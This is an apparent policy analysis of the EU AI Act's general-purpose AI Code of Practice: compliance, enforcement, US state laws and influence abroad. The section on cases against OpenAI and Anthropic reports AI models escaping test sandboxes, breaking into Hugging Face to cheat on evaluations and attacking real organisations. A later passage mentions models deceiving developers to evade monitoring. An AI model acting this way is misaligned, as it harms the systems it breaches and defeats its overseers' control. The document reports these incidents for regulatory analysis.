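In August 2025 Campos guessed that companies would have to meet about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026. Formally, this was too low, because the Commission meant to be lenient with signatories only in the first year, and since August 2026 it can hold them to all ten commitments.

Nobody has published a count of how many of the code's commitments companies meet. OpenAI's public document allows a rough check, but only of what the company says it does.

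| Commitment | What OpenAI's document contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Yearly assessment and a plan to correct lapses | Good |
| 2. Identifying risks | All four compulsory risks | Good |
| 3. Analysing risks | Probability and severity for three of the four; outside evaluators optional | Partial |
| 4. Accepting risks | Tiers for three of the four, some of them provisional | Partial |
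| 5. Safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is too high | Good |
| 6. Security | Many protections, but no stated type of attacker | Partial |
| 7. Model reports | A report for each covered model, reviewed every six months | Good |
| 8. Responsibility | Board oversight, but little on internal audit | Partial |
| 9. Incidents | A response plan and reports within legal deadlines | Good |
| 10. Records and publication | A public summary and a log of changes | Good |

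Six of the ten match well, which gives 60% if partial matches count as nothing and 80% if they count as half. Campos's figure falls inside that range, but the ratings are a matter of judgement. OpenAI had one of the two best frameworks to begin with, so the figure for Cohere or xAI could be far lower. A company could also match all ten on paper without testing its models more carefully.

How much the spending improved safety depends partly on how much of this the code caused. If the seven relevant signatories account for 80% of the danger the chapter is aimed at, and 5% to 25% of the practices it demands are both new and due to the code, then the code has so far achieved 4% to 20% of its potential effect, with 10% a reasonable middle figure. These inputs are all assumptions, but they suggest that the earlier illustration, in which a quarter of the companies changed their behaviour, was too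 generous for the first year. Enforcement could raise the figure considerably.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The campaign to simplify and delay the EU's digital rules had little effect on the rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI but did not change the duties or dates for general-purpose models.

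The code's only real setback was that the Commission lost the power to make it binding throughout the EU. This did not weaken the text that companies had signed.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) analyses a draft that gave the office sole responsibility for supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model (such as a chatbot run by the company that trained its model) and AI built into very large online platforms. The same specialists may therefore have to deal with many more products, unless the office can hire quickly.

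There is no good evidence that safety advocates protected the rules on advanced models from the Omnibus. The Commission had just spent a year producing the code, and the high-risk rules were easier to delay because the standards companies needed to comply with them were not ready.

### Enforcement powers and the people to use them

The Commission is meant to use its new powers in stages. It starts by demanding documents and information (Article 91). If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access even to the source code (Article 92). As a last step, it can order a company to correct a breach or take a model off the market (Article 93).

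Under the Act, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it uses its stronger powers. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. This may be the most promising route for safety advocates, because a binding promise to change how a company tests its models could improve safety more than a fine paid two years later.

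The fines can still be large. Three percent of worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The staff is small for powers of this size. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating advanced models has 36 people. About 33 models were above the Act's computing threshold in mid-2025, or roughly one per staff member, and the number has probably grown. The unit must also read frameworks and incident reports, write guidance and prepare legal cases. Pour Demain, one of the five safety groups, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It has an interest in a strong AI Office, but the current number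 is low even allowing for that.

The Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests that a fine on an AI company before the second half of 2027 would be surprisingly quick. The largest platforms' duties under that law began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team handling those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

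### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the office very cooperative until then and read the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

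The AI Office's August requests were a good start. In May, Christoph had argued that early requests to all signatories would establish routine supervision, whereas waiting for an accident would signal that the office only reacts. The August requests look more like routine supervision. Neither the questions nor the answers are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the office asked for test results or only checked that the right documents existed.

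The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The channel, which the chairs had asked for in 2025, restores part of what advocates lost in the final months of drafting. Employees can use it to report dangers, but it adds no protection against dismissal.

There is also a small sign that the office may read the list of risks broadly. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission said providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the four compulsory risks. Rights groups had feared that companies would treat those threats as optional.

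### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The code's first serious test came from accidents inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. The models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

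The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents in October, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The two companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The code has detailed measures on all three, so companies' promises under it probably shaped the requests.

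On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

These cases are mixed evidence that the code works. The AI Act would have let the Commission ask about the incidents even without the code. The code adds a more precise standard, for example that companies report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and test for loss of control throughout a model's life. Two signatories still failed to contain their models about a year after signing, although no set of procedures would prevent every accident.

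### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Both companies could argue that the AI Act does not cover the incidents, which happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers had quickly questioned the Commission's authority over the incidents.

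The exemption is strongest for a model that a company uses only internally. The law firm Weil advises that such models are generally outside the Act. It relies on the Act's preamble, which requires that the model not be essential for providing a product or service to others and that its use not affect individuals' rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report as finding that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face breach.

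The Commission could use those conditions to apply the Act to internal models. A company that uses an internal model to build its commercial ones may be relying on that model to provide a product. A model that breaks into another organisation's systems could affect the rights of people whose data it accesses there. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they use only internally. Seven months before the OpenAI incident, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, along with the objections to each.

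Article 2(8) covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so it would not protect tests on a model that customers could already use. One of the two OpenAI models was its flagship, Sol, and whether it was already on the market at the time could matter a great deal. The article also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. That exclusion may be of limited help to the Commission, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to attack real organisations.

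The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another approach, which treats the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then argue that a provider with an advanced model on the market has to manage that model's risks, and that the escape shows the company's procedures were inadequate. This seems more promising than claiming authority over every experimental model, though the Commission would need evidence that the same weaknesses affected the released one.

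The OpenAI breach also took place before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so OpenAI could object to a fine for it even if the duties already applied. A fine for failures that continued after that point, or for misleading answers to the October requests, would be harder to contest.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty to report. If they do, the code's reporting deadlines, the clearest gain from the drafting, would apply less often than its drafters intended.

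The Commission probably has a reasonable case over models that were already on the market and a weak one over research models that were not. The outcome matters more to the value of the safety chapter than the size of any fine does. The chapter already requires little for internal use, and OpenAI's framework covers internal models only "in some cases". The code adds no duties to the Act's, so a broad research exemption would leave the AI Office with little authority over a company's most capable models in the months before release, when advocates most wanted oversight.

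### Outside experts and who pays for them

The AI Office has 36 evaluators, so it has to get much of its expertise from outside. The Commission put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help with assessing the risks of advanced models. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate a model, and the panel can alert it to a systemic risk.

Private donors are paying for some of the work too. In 2026 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made grants of $700,000 for evaluations of manipulation. Such work could be useful because the code requires companies to measure this risk, and even OpenAI, one of the best-prepared signatories, has no settled method, judging by its documents. If nobody develops one, the state of the art that the code refers to will stay low, and the AI Office will have little basis for rejecting an exploratory approach.

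The tender is public money spent on a purpose the advocates care about, so it isn't a further cost to them. It is worth 3.6 times their estimated €2.5 million, and the 12% credit share from the previous section would attribute about €1.1 million of it to their earlier work. Even that share is too high, because Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate models whether or not a code exists, so it would have needed outside testers anyway. The spending is also only a means to safety, so if the safety benefits of enforcement count as a return, adding the money that produced them would count the same gain twice.

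The Founders Pledge grants are a cost because they came from the limited philanthropic money for AI safety, which donors could have spent elsewhere. They amount to roughly €600,000 (at about $1.17 to the euro), which would raise the central estimate from €2.5 million to €3.1 million if all of it supported the code. Some of it probably did not, since better tests for manipulation would be useful to companies and governments everywhere.

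The need for such grants suggests that the original cost estimate was incomplete. The advocates paid to help write rules that neither the companies nor the regulator yet fully know how to apply, and making those rules work may take years of further spending. This does not make the first investment a mistake, because a usable test costing a few hundred thousand euros could make an existing legal duty far more effective. The grants also carry a political risk, because critics already object to the influence of safety-minded donors on the AI Office, and a company that fails a privately funded test could attack the result by pointing to who funded it. Publishing the methods and letting researchers with other funders repeat the tests would make that attack harder.

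## Whether the code had effects outside Europe

The code probably made some models a little safer outside Europe, because a company that tests and secures a model for the European market usually sells the same model elsewhere. There is little sign that other governments copied the text. Both kinds of influence matter in judging what the advocates gained, because most leading providers are American.

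### The two forms of the Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world through the size of its market. The effect is de facto when companies apply an EU rule everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost more, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide and that it inspired privacy laws in California in 2018 and Brazil in 2020.

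The de facto Brussels effect depends heavily on what Bradford calls non-divisibility, meaning that a company cannot cheaply make one version of its product for Europe and another for everyone else. Some duties in the safety chapter are much harder to confine to a European version than others.

### Duties that travel with the model

The code's duties on risk assessment and security are hard to confine to Europe, because a model has the same weights everywhere. If a company finds that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, that finding also applies outside Europe. A thief who copies the weights from an American server has the same model that Europeans use. Other duties are easier to confine to Europe.

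| Duty | What it attaches to | Likely effect outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk estimates | The model | Strong, if the company tests before its first release anywhere |
| Security of weights | The model | Strong |
| Responsibility for risk | The company | Strong |
| Decision that the risk is acceptable | Mostly release in the EU | Uncertain |
| Safeguards, such as filters | The service | Usually strong, but a company can vary them by country |
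| Model and incident reports | The AI Office | Weak |
| Whistleblower protection | The employment contract | Weak |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, explains that the EU whistleblower directive gives enforceable protection only to employees whose contracts fall under EU law (METR, 2026). An engineer in San Francisco would normally have to rely on American law.

Release dates are the easiest thing for a company to vary by region. A company could launch a model in the United States, finish its report for the AI Office, and launch in Europe a month later. It would probably still test the model only once, before the first launch, and postpone just the paperwork. But it could also keep the model out of Europe altogether, and the code would then require no report. Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code risk slowing the deployment of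 AI in Europe. If that happened, Europeans would wait longer for new models, and people elsewhere would be no safer.

A rough estimate, based entirely on assumed inputs, is that 58% to 85% of the chapter's protective value would reach beyond Europe, with a midpoint of about 70%. It assumes that half of the value comes from duties attached to the model or the company, a quarter from release decisions and safeguards, and a quarter from reports and whistleblowing. It also assumes that 80 to 100% of the first part carries over to the rest of the world, 50 to 90% of the second and 20 to 50% of the third. The estimate covers only changes that companies make because of the code, which may so far be about a tenth of what the chapter could achieve.

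### Signs of worldwide use by companies

OpenAI's joint framework for the code and California's law on advanced AI is the best available evidence that the code had a de facto effect outside Europe. Its definition of loss of control starts with the code's wording, the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It then adds, from California's law, autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework does not set out a separate testing procedure for European customers, so a customer in Japan gets a model tested under a procedure written partly to satisfy the EU. However, OpenAI did much of this testing before the code existed.

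Other companies can combine the two sets of rules in the same way. METR (2025) published a sample framework that marks which passages come from the code and which from the Californian law. A company with one document for both would have to do extra work to remove the European parts for other markets.

Anthropic is a less clear case. It wrote its compliance framework with California in mind, and the framework's announcement lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The announcement omits manipulation, the code's distinctive addition, although Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments includes it.

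Some of the influence is from California on Europe. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework in every case, which the code does not, so Europeans may be able to read a company's safety plans because of the Californian law.

### Forecasts before and after the code

The early forecasts were more confident than the later ones. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), writing for GovAI, listed many ways the AI Act could affect companies and governments abroad, and Crum describes them as particularly confident that it would. The Act was still a proposal and had no finished chapter on general-purpose models, so their forecast could not have covered the duties in the code, which Anderljung later helped write. Also in 2022, Alex Engler expected global effects but thought companies would avoid some requirements and run their European operations separately.

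When the code came out, its drafters hoped it would have influence outside Europe, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu they called the safety chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". Chatham House thought a global impact likely but acknowledged strong disagreement about how far others will copy EU rules on AI. It advised the AI Office to share what it had learned with the international network of AI safety institutes and the OECD.

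Crum is more sceptical and prefers a theory called experimentalist governance. Governments that face the same uncertain problem each try their own rules, watch one another, and copy what seems to work. The EU is then one participant among several and learns as much as it teaches. Crum gives these reasons for expecting this with AI:

- Regulators do not yet know which harms matter most or which rules would prevent them.
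- AI companies need some regulation to make customers trust their products, so other governments have their own reasons to act.
- Customers can swap one model for another more easily than they can leave a social network, and developers can tailor products to each country.
- The AI Act consists largely of procedures and leaves many standards open, so there is less for others to copy.

The argument about tailoring works better for products built on a model, such as software in a car or a medical device, than for the model itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that only a handful of companies have the computing power, expertise and money to keep building the most advanced models. The open-endedness has also been less of a problem since the code appeared, because the code names specific risks and sets deadlines in days. Crum,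 writing in August 2025, a month before California acted, thought it was too early to measure the Act's influence abroad.

Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argued in 2025 that politics had changed more than markets. The Brussels effect is passive and works only if companies want European customers and other governments do not push back. But the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want their own models. Mok proposed replacing the effect with a "Brussels Agenda", in which Europe would defend its values, work on international standards, and support forums that include companies and civil society as well as governments. The proposal implies that the EU can no longer count on its rules spreading by themselves.

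### California and New York compared with the safety chapter

If any government copied the code, California's most likely did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, less than 12 weeks after the Commission published the code. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and RAISE takes effect in January 2027.

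The table draws on METR's comparison and, for New York, on the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | Safety chapter and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, with exceptions | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Company size | No minimum | Most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Same |
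| Framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public, with redactions | Public, and more detailed |
| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used any | Same |
| Internal use | Lighter tests before release | Risk summary to the state every three months | Same |
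| Whistleblowers | Examples only, though the EU directive applies | Ban on retaliation | Nothing |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three rely on companies' own safety frameworks but give them different legal effects. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising little. The code leaves less room for this because it requires measurable risk tiers and a safety margin.

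The EU rules also cover more models than SB 53. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in May 2026, and about fifteen more between that and the EU's lower threshold. On those figures, SB 53 would cover only OpenAI and xAI. The true number of companies is probably higher, since Anthropic also published a framework to comply with the law.

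New York has the shortest general deadline for reporting incidents, but both New York and California count fewer events as incidents than the code does. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The code's five-day deadline for serious security breaches applies even if nobody has been hurt. The European duty has a weaker legal basis, however. Herbosch notes that the Act's own definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems rather than models, so the duty comes from the Commission's guidelines and the code, neither of which is binding.

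California also requires developers to report a type of incident that the code does not list separately, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Advocates worried about loss of control would want to know about such a case long before it led to any deaths.

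For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. Late amendments cut the Californian maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's summary.

### Where the American provisions came from

The documents behind SB 53 suggest that it drew on Californian sources. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI from a group of experts. The findings at the start of SB 53 endorse the group's principles and describe company frameworks as an established industry practice, but do not mention the EU. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as enacting the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also took amendments from the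 report.

The timing fits this account. Encode AI (2025), one of SB 53's sponsors, welcomed the bill's expansion on 9 July, the day before the Commission published the code. New York's legislature had passed RAISE in June. The timing does not rule out influence, though, because the code's first three drafts were public by March 2025. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the code's transparency chapter and a co-author of the Californian report. If ideas from the work on the code entered SB 53, they probably came through people like him and were not cited.

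CSIS concludes that the rules developed together and the EU did not export its model. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used a computing threshold before the EU had chosen its own. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before chairing one of the code's working groups. Many of the same nonprofits worked on the code and the state bills, sometimes with money from the same funders, and the same few companies lobbied on all of them.

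Company safety frameworks are an obvious common source for the code and California's law. Anthropic has described the frameworks that the code requires as building on its own policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, a year before drafting of the code began. California legislators could therefore have drawn on them without reading the code.

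The evidence that New York copied California's SB 53 is clearer than the evidence that SB 53 copied the code. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed differed from SB 53 in its test for which companies it covered and its definition of severe harm. Hochul's amendments replaced these with California's $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk, including the 50-person threshold. The code and SB 53 share a few numbers, such as the 15-day deadline, but such figures are common in regulation and are weak evidence of copying.

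The California and New York laws also lack the code's most distinctive provisions. Neither law covers manipulation. California's legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York removed it too, according to CSIS. Safety advocates probably influenced the code most on external evaluation, so its removal in both states is fairly strong evidence that they did not copy the code. New York also dropped a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the part of its bill closest to the code's rule on unacceptable risk.

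In the one documented case of American legislators using the code, they used it as an argument. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, responded to the first signatures by accusing opponents of lying when they called such rules impossible to follow. Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York bill that was then awaiting Governor Hochul's decision. Their argument was good and may have made a veto harder, but it did not stop Hochul from weakening the bill. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores cited New York's own cybersecurity rules as a precedent rather than the code.

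OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant with its rules if they signed the code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, made the request in a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane 2025), and wrote that the code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. If Newsom had agreed, the code would have gained legal force in America, but signatories might have escaped California's publication rules. SB 53 as signed allows only federal rules as a substitute, and only for incident reporting.

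The advocates' work on the code therefore earns them very little credit for the American laws. If the code accounts for 0 to 10% of what these laws achieve, and the advocates account for 12% of the code, their share of what the laws achieve is at most about 1%. None of the five safety groups that worked on the code sponsored SB 53, whose sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Any safety group that lobbied for the bill directly may deserve credit for that, but it should then also count what it spent on the lobbying.

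### What the states adopted after Europe had dropped it

American law includes several ideas that the code's drafters removed or weakened. Like the code's first draft, California's SB 53 requires a public report on each new model. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. CPO Magazine judged California's transparency requirements stronger than the EU's on this point. The public reports are less detailed than what the AI Office receives, but independent researchers can read them.

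SB 53 also protects an employee responsible for managing risk who reports a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The code's third draft offered similar protection to any worker, but the drafters later removed it. California's version is narrower, and a late amendment excluded contractors.

The rules on internal use are probably the most important addition. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The code's drafters had dropped their own requirement to assess risks before internal deployment.

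Illinois has since gone further on outside checks. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company followed the required processes and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. The code does not require even this kind of annual audit.

### How the course of AI development affects Europe's influence

European rules may matter less if AI advances very quickly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, tests this against Bradford's five conditions for the de facto effect. If companies improve AI gradually and sell each version, all five hold. If governments and a few companies race towards a sudden breakthrough, three of them fail:

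- **Market size.** The winner would gain so much money and power that losing European customers would hardly matter.
- **Regulatory capacity.** EU governments would block rules that conflict with their national interests, and the EU has no diplomatic tools strong enough to change the race.
- **Inability to escape.** Developers slowed by EU rules would move away, or lose to competitors that did.

The EU would still want to regulate, and separate versions would still be expensive, but neither would help much.

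The author admitted in the comments that these scenarios combine developments that need not occur together, since progress could be fast without governments taking charge. A commenter also doubted that companies would resist regulation so strongly. As AI becomes harder to control, executives and shareholders might welcome outside rules that make it safer at a reasonable cost. Most leading Western developers signed the code during a period of rapid progress, which weakly supports the commenter's view, though signing has placed little burden on them so far.

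Events in 2026 fit neither scenario neatly. Companies still want European customers. But Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a restricted group in April, and in June the US government ordered that access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, be blocked for people who were not US citizens, according to CSIS. While such an order is in force, the European market gives the AI Office much less leverage over the models it covers.

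Models that a company uses only internally are harder for the EU to regulate. METR points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The EU's power comes mainly from controlling what companies may sell in Europe, while California can also regulate development because many of the developers work in the state. If a company spent six months using an unreleased model to automate its research, California would normally receive two summaries of the risks during that time, but the AI Office might have only the plans outlined in an earlier model report.

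AI development can outpace enforcement even for models on sale. An 18-month investigation would span three six-monthly updates to a model report and perhaps the release of several new models. By the time the Commission ruled that a test was inadequate, the company might have stopped using it. The code's references to the state of the art reduce this problem, and binding promises about future tests would too.

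The 70% estimate of the code's reach assumes that the dangerous models are ones companies sell in Europe. If there is an even chance that the most important models will do harm, or change the course of AI development, before any sale, and the code's reach would then be two thirds lower, the average falls to about 47%. Someone who expects companies to keep their best models to themselves would put the figure lower.

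## Whether Europe deserved more or less of the field's policy capacity after the US reversal

In early 2025 Europe probably deserved more of the field's policy staff, mainly to prepare for enforcement, since the drafters were already halfway through the code. By December 2026 the answer is less clear. Members of Congress have proposed bills that go further than the code, and where the next specialist should work depends largely on whether President Trump would sign one.

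### How the federal government turned away

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the most substantial federal attempt to regulate AI, though one with limited impact. Trump revoked it shortly after taking office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* calls this perhaps the best illustration of how far political interest had fallen since the first summit in the series, which Britain called the AI Safety Summit.

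That spring, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter arguing against adopting the code in its current form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). Fortune (2025) had reported in March that lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act worried the EU would water down its rules under US pressure.

American companies seemed less hostile than their government. Kroet quoted an EU official in May 2025 as saying that they were "very proactive" and that their attitude to the code had not changed when the administration did. Meta was the exception and had announced in February that it would not sign.

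In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission changed from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

The administration also challenged state laws. After a White House order on a national framework for AI policy, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill proposed temporarily overriding certain state AI laws. But the Colorado law has little to do with catastrophic risk, and California and New York both went ahead with their laws on the most advanced models.

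The federal government did not shut safety advocates out completely. The German Marshall Fund describes AI safety as a rare issue on which Washington still had regulatory momentum and some bipartisan agreement, and CAISI kept testing models under its new name.

### What reopened in Washington

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing advanced models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The tests cover only one of the code's four compulsory risks.

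A second order and an accord with industry followed on 29 September. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals (announcement quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

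The accord covers some things that the code does not. Meta, which refused to sign the code, is one of the six, and the code has no general requirement for an outside audit. But the accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

American safety groups had asked for more. On 16 September a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote to the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and examination of models before companies use them internally as well as before release. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

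The November elections improved AI safety advocates' chances in the US. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Hashim added that pro-safety political action committees (campaign funds) had done well while the industry's had done badly, and expected a strong bill to pass in the first few months of 2027.

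On those seat numbers, the Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder, because it would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican members of the House. The veto is therefore still the main obstacle, and Revell (2026) also stresses it in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

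*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious proposals existed by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, before internal use as well as release |
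| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, which could rule out fully automated AI research. The code contains no comparable measure. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

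None of the three would override stronger state laws. As recently as July, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### The case for moving people to Europe

Europe's main attraction is that its rules have legal force. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) described the EU as "furthest ahead" because the AI Office was about to become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced models, while CAISI and its British counterpart depend on companies' cooperation. The Talos Network makes the same argument in its appeal for donations, and adds that Europe needs knowledgeable people to draft and enforce its laws. It also says the code heavily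 influenced US state legislation, but the evidence for this is weak.

The Centre for Future Generations calls the EU "the best available lever" for overseeing new technologies, though not the only one. In *AI preparedness*, it has also urged Europe to promote the code as a worldwide baseline for safety. The Centre and Talos both depend on donors who believe European work matters. Founders Pledge has less of a stake because it can give anywhere.

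The other common argument for putting more people in Europe is that few were working there. An early-2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance*, counted only about five full-time equivalents from the effective altruism movement working on AI governance in the EU, so one more person could make an unusual difference. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) The post also argued that building the trust and contacts needed for influential positions takes years, and that if people worried about AGI stayed away, others would hold those positions when the important decisions came.

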